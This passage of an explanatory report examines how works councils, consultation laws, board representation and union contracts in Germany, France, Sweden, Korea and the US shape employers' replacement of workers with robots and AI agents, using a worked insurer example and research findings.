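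The agent will pass difficult claims to the remaining clerks and record how quickly each of them responds. That makes it a system that can monitor staff, so the insurer needs the council's consent. If the council refuses, the insurer can take the dispute to the conciliation committee, which must weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees. The committee might allow the agent but require the insurer to delete individual records after 30 days and to forbid managers to rate clerks by their speed. Under this rule, the committee cannot ban the agent on the grounds that 70 people will lose their jobs.

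A works council can have more control over software that helps clerks than over software that replaces them, because an agent that handled every claim alone and recorded nothing about employees might not need the council's consent.

The right to refuse consent can still protect jobs indirectly, because delay costs the employer money. If the agent saves €48,000 a year for each clerk it replaces, as in the earlier example, the insurer loses €280,000 in savings for each month of delay, or about €1.1 million in a four-month dispute. It might promise to dismiss fewer people to get consent sooner. The council must also consent to overtime, which an insurer could need while it installs a new system. Findeisen and colleagues note that strong rights on some matters give employers a reason to cooperate on others.

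The 70 dismissals count as a major change to the business, so the insurer must also try to agree with the council on whether, when and how to make them. Either side can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate, though the mediator can't impose a decision, as Eurofound explains. If mediation fails, the dispute can go to the conciliation committee, but on this question the committee can only encourage a settlement. If the two sides still don't agree, the insurer can go ahead with the dismissals. If it skips the negotiations, the workers it dismisses can sue for compensation.

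The committee can impose a social plan, a binding agreement that compensates workers for losses from a major change. The committee must consider the workers' chances of finding other work, and the plan must not endanger the company or the remaining jobs. A worker who turns down a reasonable alternative job in the company receives no compensation.

German severance talks often start at half a month's pay for each year of service. At that rate, a clerk with 12 years' service and a salary of €60,000 would receive €30,000, and the plan for all 70 clerks would cost €2.1 million. The insurer would recover this from the agent's savings in seven and a half months. If a more generous plan paid each clerk a full year's salary, the insurer would recover the cost in 15 months.

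The insurer must then consult the council about each of the 70 dismissals, and any notice it gives without doing so is void. The council can object if, for example, a clerk could do another job after reasonable retraining. Under the act the insurer can give notice despite the objection, although Findeisen and colleagues describe the objection as a veto that only a labour court can overrule. If the council has objected and the clerk sues, she can keep her job and pay until the case ends, unless a court releases the insurer from having to keep her on. A long case would be expensive for the insurer, so it has a reason to offer her a better settlement.

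The insurer could avoid much of this by waiting for clerks to leave and not replacing them. It could also dismiss fewer people, since at a site with 600 employees, a staff cut alone leads to an enforceable social plan only if the employer dismisses at least 60. The council could argue that the agent is an "entirely new" way of working, which counts as a major change in its own right, but the two sides could dispute that for some time. New companies are exempt from imposed social plans for their first four years, so a start-up competing with the insurer could replace its own clerks without owing them one.

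### France and Sweden: talk first, then the employer decides

French employers must consult an elected body, the social and economic committee, before they introduce new technology that affects working conditions. They must wait for its opinion but don't have to follow it. An article about a Nanterre case on *Mondaq*, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, estimates that consultation can delay an AI system by a month, or by two if the committee brings in an expert.

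In February 2025 a court suspended a company's new AI applications, even though the company described them as a pilot. Employees had been using some of them for months, so the judge treated the pilot as the start of the rollout, according to *Intelligence artificielle*, by the law firm CMS. The court also fined the company, Ogletree Deakins reports. In July a court in Créteil suspended generative AI at Groupe Moniteur and Gisi, two publishers of trade magazines. It found that the technology was likely to affect journalists' working conditions, according to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by the union SNJ.

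In a later case, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026) required consultation over new software that did not do substantially more than the AI software it was meant to replace. Two divisions of CS Group France used the old software to record employees' skills and produce their CVs. The company told the committee about the two new programs in September 2025 but did not consult it. The committee sued, and the company suspended the rollout while it waited for the decision. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* explains that the judge required consultation because the company planned to extend the programs to all its employees and use the data in annual reviews.

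Courts have also ruled for employers. In September 2025 a Paris court found that a company could update its personnel chatbot without consultation, because neither the technology nor its functions had changed in a way that affected staff. In February 2026 the same court ruled that a company did not have to consult on Microsoft's Copilot 365, an assistant that helps employees with some of their tasks (CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*).

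The French right covers more than the German right to refuse consent, since it applies whether or not the software monitors workers. It is also weaker, because a suspension ends once the employer has completed the consultation, and the committee can't ask an arbitrator to decide whether the software should be used.

In Sweden, the Co-Determination Act of 1976 requires an employer to negotiate with a union before deciding on a major change. If local talks fail, the union can take the matter to national level. The employer normally has to wait until these talks end, but can then do what it originally planned. If it decides before negotiating, it owes damages. A Swedish insurer would therefore have to discuss the AI agent with the union before committing itself, but could buy it even if the union objected. Most Swedish workers are covered by a union contract, so this duty applies in many small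 workplaces, which in Germany rarely have a works council.

### When German plants bought their first robots

The best evidence on what works councils do during automation comes from Findeisen and colleagues. They used a German survey of about 15,000 workplaces to find plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and linked the survey to official records of each worker's jobs and pay. They studied production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at their plant for at least two years before the robots arrived.

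They paired each of these workers with a similar one at a plant that had never used robots. The two had to match on sex, nationality, full-time or part-time work, broad occupation, industry and whether their plant had a council. The pairs were also similar in pay, experience, plant size and their plant's general pay level. The final sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

Findeisen and colleagues then measured how much difference a council made during automation:

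council effect = (A − B) − (C − D)

A and B are the changes for workers at plants with a council, where A covers plants that bought robots and B covers plants that did not. C and D are the same changes at plants without a council. If council plants are better at keeping staff whether or not they buy robots, that advantage appears in both A and B and cancels out.

Workers whose employer bought robots were about 4 percentage points more likely than their matched counterparts to still be at the same plant three years later, but only in plants with a works council. The difference is large, since only about 12% of workers left their plant over the three years.

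Works councils helped older workers most. Among workers aged 55 to 60 without a council, the chance of having any job fell by about 3 percentage points after robots arrived. A council raised that chance by about 2 points. Younger workers who left mostly found new jobs, so a council made little difference to whether they were employed. Among the telephone operators, too, older workers had the most trouble finding other work.

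Councils made no measurable difference to average pay. But workers in routine manual jobs, which robots can most easily take over, earned about 3.5% more with a council than they would have without one, because their pay held steady after automation instead of falling. Councils can't normally negotiate wages, but they have a say in workers' pay grades, so they can resist attempts to downgrade people whose work has become simpler. In a shorter account of the study, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limited the earnings gains of employees outside production. Part of the benefit may therefore have come at the expense of better-paid colleagues rather than the owners.

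Plants with a works council were about as likely to adopt robots as plants without one, and had about as many per worker. But the share of their robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. Fenced robots tend to be larger and more productive.

Plants with a council also trained more people than similar robot-buying plants without one. The table shows the differences, and only those in bold are statistically significant.

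| Lead of plants with a council | Before the robots | Around the purchase | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers trained in a year | 5 points | **14.5 points** | 7 points |
| Value added per worker | 12% | 16% | **30%** |

Oliver Schlenker, one of the researchers, suggests in ZEW's *Technologisation* that councils help the employer choose suitable robots and make sure the workforce can use them. The study also offers the theory that if a council makes it expensive to displace people, the employer should give up so-so automation and buy only robots that raise productivity a lot. That theory fits the better robots, but it also implies fewer robots, which the study did not find. Schlenker's explanation therefore seems more convincing.

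The evidence on productivity is also much weaker than the evidence on jobs. Most of the productivity comparisons cover fewer than 200 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues present the figures as descriptive. A well-managed company could have a council, good robots and a large training budget without one causing the others.

The results on jobs also have weaknesses. The method assumes that other changes that came with buying robots, such as an expansion, were similar in plants with and without a council. When the researchers controlled for plant size and for investment in buildings and computers, the gain in retention remained but became less precise. They also calculated their margins of error as if the matched pairs were independent. Workers at the same plant share robots and managers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

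### Who did not benefit

The gain in retention appeared only where employers could easily find new workers, and was clearest in the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy. Where labour was scarce, plants kept about as many of their workers with or without a council, presumably because managers did not want to lose people they would struggle to replace.

Plants with a council also hired fewer new people around the time they bought robots than plants without one. Total employment changed similarly in both groups, so the councils seem to have shifted jobs towards incumbent workers rather than increased the number of jobs. Some people who would otherwise have been hired missed out on jobs, as happened under the dockers' and printers' attrition guarantees.

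### Why councils may slow software but not robots

In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018) found that managers at German workplaces with a works council rated their digital equipment slightly lower than managers at similar workplaces without one, at 5.8 instead of 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The managers gave these ratings in 2016, comparing their equipment with that of others in their industry. The figures are adjusted for size, industry, the makeup of the workforce and other differences. Before adjustment, workplaces with a council had higher ratings on average, but they were also much larger.

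Genz and colleagues suggest that councils slow the process because managers have to inform and persuade them. The gap was about 0.4 points at workplaces where nobody had a physically demanding job, and it disappeared where all the workers did. Councils there may welcome machines that take over heavy lifting. This exception is less certain than the main result, because it was no longer statistically significant for equipment once the researchers reweighted the sample to make the two groups more alike. Even if the exception is real, it offers little reassurance about offices, where few people do heavy work.

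*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in the EU. After adjustment for size, industry, country and other traits, workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics than those without one. Only about 7% of all workplaces used robots, so 1.4 points is a sizeable difference, but 3.8 points is modest for data analytics, which 45% used.

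The link between employee representation and robot use was weaker once Belloc and colleagues accounted for how much influence representatives had over training, working time and the organisation of work. This suggests that representation may help firms adopt robots by making it easier to reorganise jobs around new technology. The link was also strongest where many people did unpleasant or physically demanding tasks, which is consistent with the German exception.

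Belloc and colleagues then looked for a better test in Italy, where workers have the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and below that size should otherwise be similar. Representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by 6 points but had no significant effect on robots. It also increased training, and employment did not change. The digital result depends partly on the method. Some of Italy's dismissal rules also apply at the same firm size, and although they tried to allow for this, the effects of those rules are hard to separate completely from the effects of representation.

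These results could all be true. A robot behind a fence records little about the people around it, so a German works council has few grounds to refuse consent. Digital tools often record what each worker does, which gives the council much more power to delay them. Representatives in many other European countries have only a right to consultation, so they can contribute ideas about new software but can't hold it up for long. The questions in the two surveys also differed, and a German manager whose company uses data analytics can still think it lags behind its competitors.

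The main difficulty is that works councils are not randomly assigned. Workers may set one up because they expect job cuts, which would make councils look worse than they are, but they may also find it easier to set one up where managers are cooperative, which would make councils look better. Genz and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion for reasons like these.

### Workers on the board

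In Germany workers also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints the company's top managers and takes part in decisions on large investments. Worker representatives generally fill a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. Even with half the seats, they can't normally outvote the shareholders, because the chair comes from the shareholders' side and has a casting vote.

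A German reform in August 1994 allows a cleaner test of the effects of worker directors than any available for works councils. Until then, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of board seats, whatever their size. The reform ended this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker directors permanently. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the reform. It used limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check for other changes at the time.

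Jäger and colleagues found that corporations with worker directors used more capital, outsourced less and produced more per worker than corporations without them. The theory of hold-up predicts the opposite effect on investment, with owners investing less when workers gain power. In a summary of the 2021 version, they put the long-term capital stock of corporations with worker directors at 40% to 50% above that of corporations without them, though in the paper itself they say only that worker directors "if anything" increase investment.

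NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* estimated that the effect on workers' wages was close to zero, and its data rule out an increase of more than about 4%. The study also found no clear effect on profits.

Jäger and colleagues suggest that worker directors may use their influence to encourage investment instead of demanding higher wages. Investment can secure a factory's future, which matters to people who expect to work there for decades. Worker directors who need shareholders' votes also have a reason to be moderate. The researchers could not tell whether the extra investment was efficient or left less money for dividends.

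The study's findings make it hard to argue that giving workers a minority of board seats keeps new equipment out. They don't show how worker directors respond to automation, because the study's measure of capital includes buildings and vehicles as well as machines that replace people. Most of these corporations could also have had works councils, so board seats might have a different effect in a country without such councils.

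### How councils are dealing with AI

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, surveyed 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. All had a works council and at least 50 employees, and most were in industries likely to use AI. The share using AI in regular operation rose from 50% to 62% in a year (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026, *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*). Works councils have evidently not prevented rapid adoption, though we can't tell whether it would have been faster without them.

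Many councils do not take part in the way the law intends. In 2025 about 53% were involved when their company introduced new technology, but only 35% were involved in planning it, when they would have had the best chance of influencing its design. According to Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, managers regularly include the council in about half the companies, and in the other half the council has to fight even for its legal rights.

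Councils are becoming more active on AI, however. The number with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, or roughly one in eight of the councils interviewed. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12, so changes in the sample don't fully explain the increase. Over the same period, the share of councils that had done nothing to build up their knowledge of AI fell from 70% to 51%.

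Only 17% of works councils used their right to an outside expert in 2025, almost the same as the year before. Since the company has to pay for an expert on AI, it has a reason to argue that a program is not AI, and 28% of councils reported disputes over the definition of AI. Some councils may also have trouble finding experts who know the system their company wants to buy.

Employers complain that the process is too slow. In *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for personnel directors, Brenscheidt (2026) argues that AI changes faster than co-determination can respond. A company might spend months negotiating over a system, only for the supplier to update it and the council to ask for new talks. Separate negotiations on data protection, performance reviews and training can also run at once.

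Brenscheidt gives no figures for the delay, and the guide presents the employer's side, but the complaint is plausible and fits the lower digital ratings that Genz and colleagues found. Brenscheidt recommends one master agreement for the group of companies or its German operations, with additions for particular systems. The agreement would set different rules for different kinds of use, such as decision support and automation, and the two sides would renegotiate only when the software changed significantly. This would save both sides time, but it could weaken the council if the agreement defined significant changes too narrowly. A program that drafts letters for claims clerks could gradually become an agent that settles the claims, without any single update large enough to require new talks.

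So far, about a third of managers and a third of councils report a slight fall in employment because of AI, and most of the rest report no effect. Among companies that had become more productive with AI, 40% said they had used some of the gain to reduce staff, 70% to cut overtime and 47% to make work less intense. Shorter hours and a lighter workload give workers a share of the gain that doesn't appear in wage figures. But every company in the survey had a council, so it is impossible to tell from these answers whether councils won those benefits or managers would have chosen them anyway.

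## What union contracts now say about AI

German works councils have rights over workplace technology by law, while American unions must negotiate theirs contract by contract. The AI clauses in American contracts mostly govern how an employer introduces AI, and few limit job cuts afterwards.

| What the clause provides | Example | What a worker gets if AI can do her job |
|---|---|---|
| Notice or a joint committee | New York Times technology staff | Information, and perhaps time to prepare |
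| Bargaining before use | ZeniMax, a video game company | Whatever terms the union can negotiate |
| Consent and payment | Film and television actors | Control over copies of herself, and pay for their use |
| Severance, retraining and notice | Las Vegas hotel workers | Money and help with moving to another job |
| No layoffs caused by AI | Eastern Illinois University | Her job, if the union can show that AI was the cause |

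Nobody has a full count of the technology clauses in union contracts. The UC Berkeley Labor Center keeps an inventory, but its examples are not a representative sample. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) has the best figures, from a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one clause on software that monitors or manages workers. Clauses requiring notice were the most common. More than 40% didn't know what their contract said, so the true share could be much higher. The survey did not ask about layoffs.

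More union contracts now include AI clauses. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts that mention AI, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). In November 2026, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had won their first AI clause.

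### Newsrooms: a clause that worked, and one that only starts a conversation

Politico's contract with its journalists requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduces technology that would substantially change their jobs. It also requires human oversight when the company uses AI to gather news. In 2024 Politico began publishing AI summaries of live political events and later offered subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports. The union objected that it had received no notice and that the tools made errors. An arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract, and the company later dismantled the tools, the trade site Allwork.Space reports.

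The Politico clause was enforceable, but the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared. The union could also point to published mistakes. The clause would probably not stop Politico if it built an accurate tool, gave 60 days' notice and bargained in good faith.

The New York Times's technology staff won their contract after an eight-day strike. The contract creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", which must meet twice a year if the union asks, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The committee gives the union information it can use in the next negotiations, but a duty to discuss AI doesn't oblige the company to change its plans. At ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, managers must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, and the contract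 says AI should support workers rather than replace them.

### Hollywood: control over copies, not over the number of jobs

US screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their contract removes one way a studio could save money with AI, though it does not ban its use. A studio can't treat AI as a writer. If it gives a screenwriter an AI draft, it must tell her that AI produced it, and it can't pay her the lower rewrite fee on the grounds that a script already exists. It also can't require her to use AI.

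Another clause from 2023 could protect more jobs, although it doesn't mention AI. Once a studio has approved a television series, in most cases it must hire a minimum number of writers, even if AI lets them work faster. The minimum ranges from three writers for a series of up to six episodes to six for one of 13 or more. But the studio doesn't have to make the series. The writers' union reported that television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, which included part of the strike and followed cuts in the number of series. AI clauses could not prevent job losses caused by a strike or by studios making fewer series.

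The AI terms in the writers' contract barely changed when it came up for renewal in 2026, according to LRI Online, the website of a consultancy that advises employers. The writers therefore kept their 2023 terms while AI improved rapidly, but they gained little more.

Actors won the right to consent before a studio makes or uses a digital replica of them. If a studio uses a replica made for a particular film to play scenes the actor did not perform, it generally owes her a day's pay for each day she would have worked. This shares the gains from AI unusually directly, because the studio pays the actor for work she no longer has to do. It also gives studios less reason to use replicas to cut wages, though they still save on sets, crew and travel.

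Consent protects the person whom the AI imitates but does much less for other actors who could have played the part. In May 2025 the actors' union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law, over an AI voice for Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite. The estate of James Earl Jones, the original voice, had agreed to it. The union complained that the company had replaced work that living voice actors could do without giving notice or bargaining. The film and television contract similarly requires notice and bargaining if a producer wants to use a wholly synthetic performer instead of a person, but does not give the union a veto.

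### Kaiser Permanente: many promises to talk, and an older promise on jobs

The health company Kaiser Permanente has more than 240,000 employees, about 62,000 of whom belong to the Alliance of Health Care Unions. In 2025 each side appointed 17 negotiators to work out terms on AI. The group met six times over three and a half months, for two or three days at a time. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) give an inside account of the talks in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. They call the result a landmark, but Kochan had advised both sides on the subject beforehand, and both had the right to comment on a draft of the study.

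The main dispute was over when to involve workers. Union negotiators wanted to take part from the moment Kaiser defined a problem that AI might solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser planned a rollout, after it had chosen the software. One of them warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to many contract grievances because nobody could say when an idea began. The union side repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, but managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible in such a decentralised company.

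The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), settles little of this. It creates a task force of five union and five management members, which can discuss planned technology and make recommendations. Kaiser's existing teams of frontline workers and managers, of which there are about 3,500, can suggest uses for AI. The text provides for human evaluation and the ability to intervene, but only "as appropriate". One of its firmer terms requires Kaiser to tell the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, but this applies "per local practice", and disputes about it go through the local contract's procedure.

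Kochan and colleagues concede that the opening statement of principles contains no clear, enforceable guardrails. They suggest that local agreements may cover such protections more fully.

The terms contain no new limit on layoffs because the unions already had one. The Employment and Income Security Agreement, which dates from the early years of a partnership that began in 1997, protects workers from layoffs during restructuring or technological change. Kochan and colleagues write that it was especially helpful when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions (2026) kept it in force in a memorandum they signed in March. Because the agreement covers restructuring as well as technological change, it would still apply if Kaiser described an AI layoff as a restructuring.

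That older promise may also explain why the AI talks were so cooperative, since it gave workers less reason to resist new software. The negotiations over pay went much worse. The Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025, one of them struck for another four weeks early in 2026, and Kaiser withdrew from national talks in February. The two sides then attached the AI terms to each local contract. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced in April that workers had ratified 52 of these contracts.

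One of the unions, OFNHP (2026), told its members that moving many national terms into local contracts would let it file grievances when Kaiser broke them. This probably helps little with AI, since a union can hardly win a grievance over a recommendation that the employer considered and rejected. In July 2026, The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reported that call-centre nurses complained that AI and monitoring tools put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. The complaints show what the task force would have to fix, but they are not a fair test of the new terms, which had been in force for only a few months, and most Kaiser employees are outside the Alliance.

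### Las Vegas: a price for each job

The Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, won new five-year contracts with the largest casino companies in late 2023. Employers must give advance notice of technology that affects jobs and train workers for the new jobs it creates. A worker who loses her job to technology can seek another position in the company or take severance of $2,000 for each year of service.

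A worker with ten years' service would receive $20,000. If an AI agent saved the employer $48,000 a year, as in the earlier examples, the severance would delay payback by five months. That delay is too short to stop a company from buying technology that works well, but it could deter so-so automation. A kiosk that saved $5,000 a year for each job it replaced would take four years to cover the severance alone.

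The payment is a fixed dollar amount, which has the same drawback for workers as the West Coast dockers' fixed sum. But under the Las Vegas terms, each employer owes the money directly to the worker it displaces, so there is no fund that could run out.

### When is a layoff the "direct result" of AI?

Bans on AI layoffs and severance for them both depend on establishing that AI was the cause. Many technology clauses apply only when a layoff is the "direct result" of a new system. Eastern Illinois University's contract with its faculty union, for example, bars layoffs caused by generative AI. A university whose enrolment is falling could introduce AI tutors, lay off lecturers a year later and give the drop in enrolment as the reason.

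In American arbitration, the union usually has to prove that the employer broke the contract, except in disputes about discipline. It can ask the employer for relevant information, such as how many tasks the software completes, but the employer designs the system and keeps the records. An employer bound by a no-layoff clause gains by denying that software took over a worker's job, whereas employers in the Spanish dismissal cases tried to prove it. Ticking New York's automation box would give a union useful evidence, which may be another reason no employer had done so by February 2026.

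Even honest records may not show whether AI caused a layoff. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and a contract that forbids layoffs as a direct result of AI. AI makes each clerk 25% more productive, so the insurer would need only 80 of them for the same number of claims. But claims also fall by 10%, so it needs only 72. It lays off 28 clerks, and it is unclear how many of those layoffs AI caused.

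- If AI had not arrived, the insurer would have needed 90 clerks, so AI made a difference to 18 jobs.
- If claims had not fallen, it would have needed 80, so the fall made a difference to 8.
- Either change alone would have removed the other 2.

An arbitrator could reasonably protect either 18 or 20 clerks. An arbitrator who took "direct" to mean that the software must take over a clerk's whole job might protect none, because the AI only helped clerks work faster.

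The insurer can avoid the argument by not replacing clerks who leave. If 12% leave each year, 77 remain after two years and 68 after three, which is fewer than it needs. The clause never applies because the insurer never lays anyone off. The insurer can also give the work to a firm that uses AI and say that the outsourcing caused the layoffs, unless the contract restricts outsourcing too.

A union could close some of these gaps with better wording. The contract could treat any layoff in a department within, say, 18 months of AI's introduction there as caused by AI unless the employer proves otherwise. It could require the employer to report unfilled posts or, as the screenwriters' contract does, to keep a minimum number of staff. Or it could limit layoffs whatever the cause. Technology workers at the University of California say in Tech Policy Press that their contract protects them from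 "unilateral layoffs" and lets them bargain over the deployment of AI. The labour law professor Anne Lofaso expects unions to seek clauses that preserve work for their members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*.

Broader clauses cost the employer more, so a union would have to give up more to get them. An insurer that can't lay off anyone for any reason bears the whole risk of a fall in business. A narrow AI clause costs the employer little, partly because it may never apply.

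### What American employers must bargain over

A union with no AI clause may still have some rights under federal labour law, which requires private employers to bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. It is uncertain whether this duty covers a decision to replace workers with AI, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question directly.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's staff to save about $225,000 a year. The Court held that the manufacturer should have bargained over the decision, because the same work continued in the same plant, the company had invested no capital, and it aimed to cut labour costs, which a union could help with. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote separately that the ruling did not reach decisions at "the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investment in labour-saving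 machinery.

In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed its 35 employees there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision. For decisions of this kind, an employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance and the order of layoffs. In a footnote, the Court expressly declined to decide whether employers must bargain over automation.

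An employer that buys an AI agent will cite Stewart's remark about machinery. The union will reply that an agent is more like the contractor in *Fibreboard*, because the employer rents it by the month, invests little, sells the same service as before and mainly wants to save on wages. The union's argument is stronger for an AI agent than it would have been for a container crane, but it weakens if the employer rebuilds its whole business around the software.

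If the decision itself is a compulsory subject of bargaining, the employer can't act until the two sides reach an agreement or a genuine deadlock, and once the contract has expired the union may strike over it. If the employer skips the talks, the Labor Board can order it to restore the old arrangement and pay the workers for lost wages. If only the effects of the decision are compulsory, the employer can go ahead with it. The usual remedy for refusing to discuss effects is limited back pay, often as little as two weeks, which is about $2,300 for a clerk who earns $60,000 a year.

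Even the stronger duty does not give the union a veto, because an employer may impose its final offer after a deadlock. A union may also have given up its right to bargain by signing a contract with a broad management-rights clause. The Labor Board has switched between two tests for deciding whether it did. One requires only general wording that covers the employer's action. The other, which the board restored in December 2024, requires a clear and unmistakable waiver, so a clause that never mentions new technology is less likely to count.

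Employers can agree to discuss more than the law requires, as Kaiser did. Public universities such as Eastern Illinois come under state rather than federal labor law, and some states define the duty to bargain differently.

Since March 2026, South Korean unions have been able to strike lawfully over management decisions that affect working conditions. The change came soon after a dispute at Hyundai Motor. The company had announced that it would use Atlas humanoid robots at its factory in Georgia from 2028, and it planned capacity to build 30,000 robots a year. In January 2026 its Korean union declared that it would not let a single such robot into the workplace without an agreement.

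The union can credibly threaten to disrupt production in Korea, where Hyundai still makes a large share of its cars. But the Korean contract doesn't cover the Georgia factory, the location of the first robots, so Hyundai can develop the technology there and move production to that factory if Korean workers refuse the robots. The London newspaper owners used a new building in much the same way. Korean workers could still win job guarantees by withholding their consent, but Hyundai will probably offer less once it has shown that the robots work elsewhere.

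### Bargaining for a whole industry

An employer that signs a generous AI clause has to compete with others that have not. If a unionised insurer owes $20,000 to each of 1,000 clerks it replaces, it pays $20 million that its non-union rivals don't, and in US finance almost every rival is non-union. Sectoral bargaining would remove this disadvantage by setting minimum terms for every employer in an industry.

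The Center for American Progress report *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes. The think tank's earlier explainer, *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*, cites an OECD finding that union agreements cover a high and stable share of workers only in countries where sectoral bargaining predominates. It adds that workers keep their coverage when firms close, restructure or contract work out. The West German printers' agreement of 1978, which also bound publishers, is a good example of sectoral bargaining.

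The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from November 2026, prioritises making ordinary bargaining easier. It supports the PRO Act, a bill that would strengthen the rights to organise and strike. The institute wrote the brief as part of a series with the union federation's technology institute. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* notes that the PRO Act does not include sectoral bargaining, which would need separate legislation.

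Employers object that common terms ignore differences between firms. A large insurer can afford $20,000 a clerk more easily than a small one that automates to survive. Employers also object to being bound by a deal they did not negotiate, and warn that rules on AI will be out of date before the agreement expires. These are serious problems, although an agreement could set lower payments for small firms and allow the parties to reopen its technology terms. Large companies might also welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, which is a risk for both customers and small firms.

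Another weakness of severance is that a start-up that never employed claims clerks has nobody to compensate, even if the agreement binds it. A levy on each claim that software settles, similar to the New York dockers' tax on containers, would apply to the start-up too, but it would also make useful software more expensive for customers.

Political support may not last either. New Zealand passed a law on industry-wide agreements in 2022, despite strong opposition from employers' groups. A new government repealed it in December 2023, before anyone had completed an agreement.

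American states have limited room to act alone, because federal law governs bargaining for most private employees. *Model State Sectoral Bargaining Law*, from Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, offers states a template for sector-wide bargaining, which would complement agreements at individual workplaces. States could use it most safely for groups that federal labour law leaves out, which include farm and domestic workers but not insurance clerks.

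For office workers, a state could instead create an industry standards board. Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* explores this option alongside sectoral bargaining. Such a board typically brings together representatives of workers, employers and the public to recommend or set minimum terms, which apply as law rather than as a contract. States already have some power over severance. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a Maine law that required employers who closed a plant to make a one-off payment to its workers. A similar law for jobs lost to AI might survive a legal challenge, but it would need a workable test of whether AI had caused the loss.

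## Whether any of these rules could hold back AI agents

Most of the machines in the earlier cases were expensive and slow to install. AT&T needed two to three years to prepare a telephone exchange for dial service, and automated port cranes may take ten years or more to pay for themselves. An insurer can rent AI agents by the month, try them on one kind of claim and extend them to most other kinds within a year.

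A rule that delays purchases may not apply to AI agents, because a supplier can add new abilities in an update to software an insurer already uses. The agents' low set-up cost also removes much of a union's bargaining power. A shipping line loses money every day its crane stands idle, but an insurer facing a strike can cancel its subscription or give the agents more work.

The dockers could hold up containers because ships had to come to a port. An insurer can send claims to an office abroad, or to a firm with no union, without first building a plant like the one at Wapping.

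The low cost of setting up AI agents gives workers one advantage. An employer that changes its mind loses little, so a court could order it to restore jobs without making it scrap an expensive plant. Commonwealth Bank reversed its 45 job cuts within weeks.

### What slows employers down without any rule

Companies often take much longer to reorganise work than to buy software. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. About 12% used generative AI for their job, ranging from under 3% to about 25% by country. Henseke found no clear sign that it had changed their tasks. The interviews are too old to cover today's agents, and use has since spread quickly. In the United States, the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026, according to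 research that Henseke cites.

Paderborn University's *Gestaltungsanker für Arbeitsplatz-KI* (2026), a paper on financial firms, cites case studies with productivity gains of 15% to 40%, but also an estimate that about 95% of AI pilots bring no lasting benefit. It attributes these failures mainly to a poor fit between the technology, the staff and the way the firm works. That explanation is plausible, but the 95% figure is hard to reconcile with the Weizenbaum Institute's survey, in which 62% of German companies had AI in regular operation.

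Large insurers and banks are also easier to regulate than most employers. They need a licence to sell to the public, so they can't simply close and reopen under another name. In Germany nearly all of them are big enough to have a works council.

Some of the work AI agents could take over legally requires a person. Many US states license the adjusters who settle insurance claims. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. EU data protection law generally lets people ask for human review of important decisions made by software alone. Like most of California's 2026 laws, these rules don't set staffing numbers.

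### One insurer under eight rules

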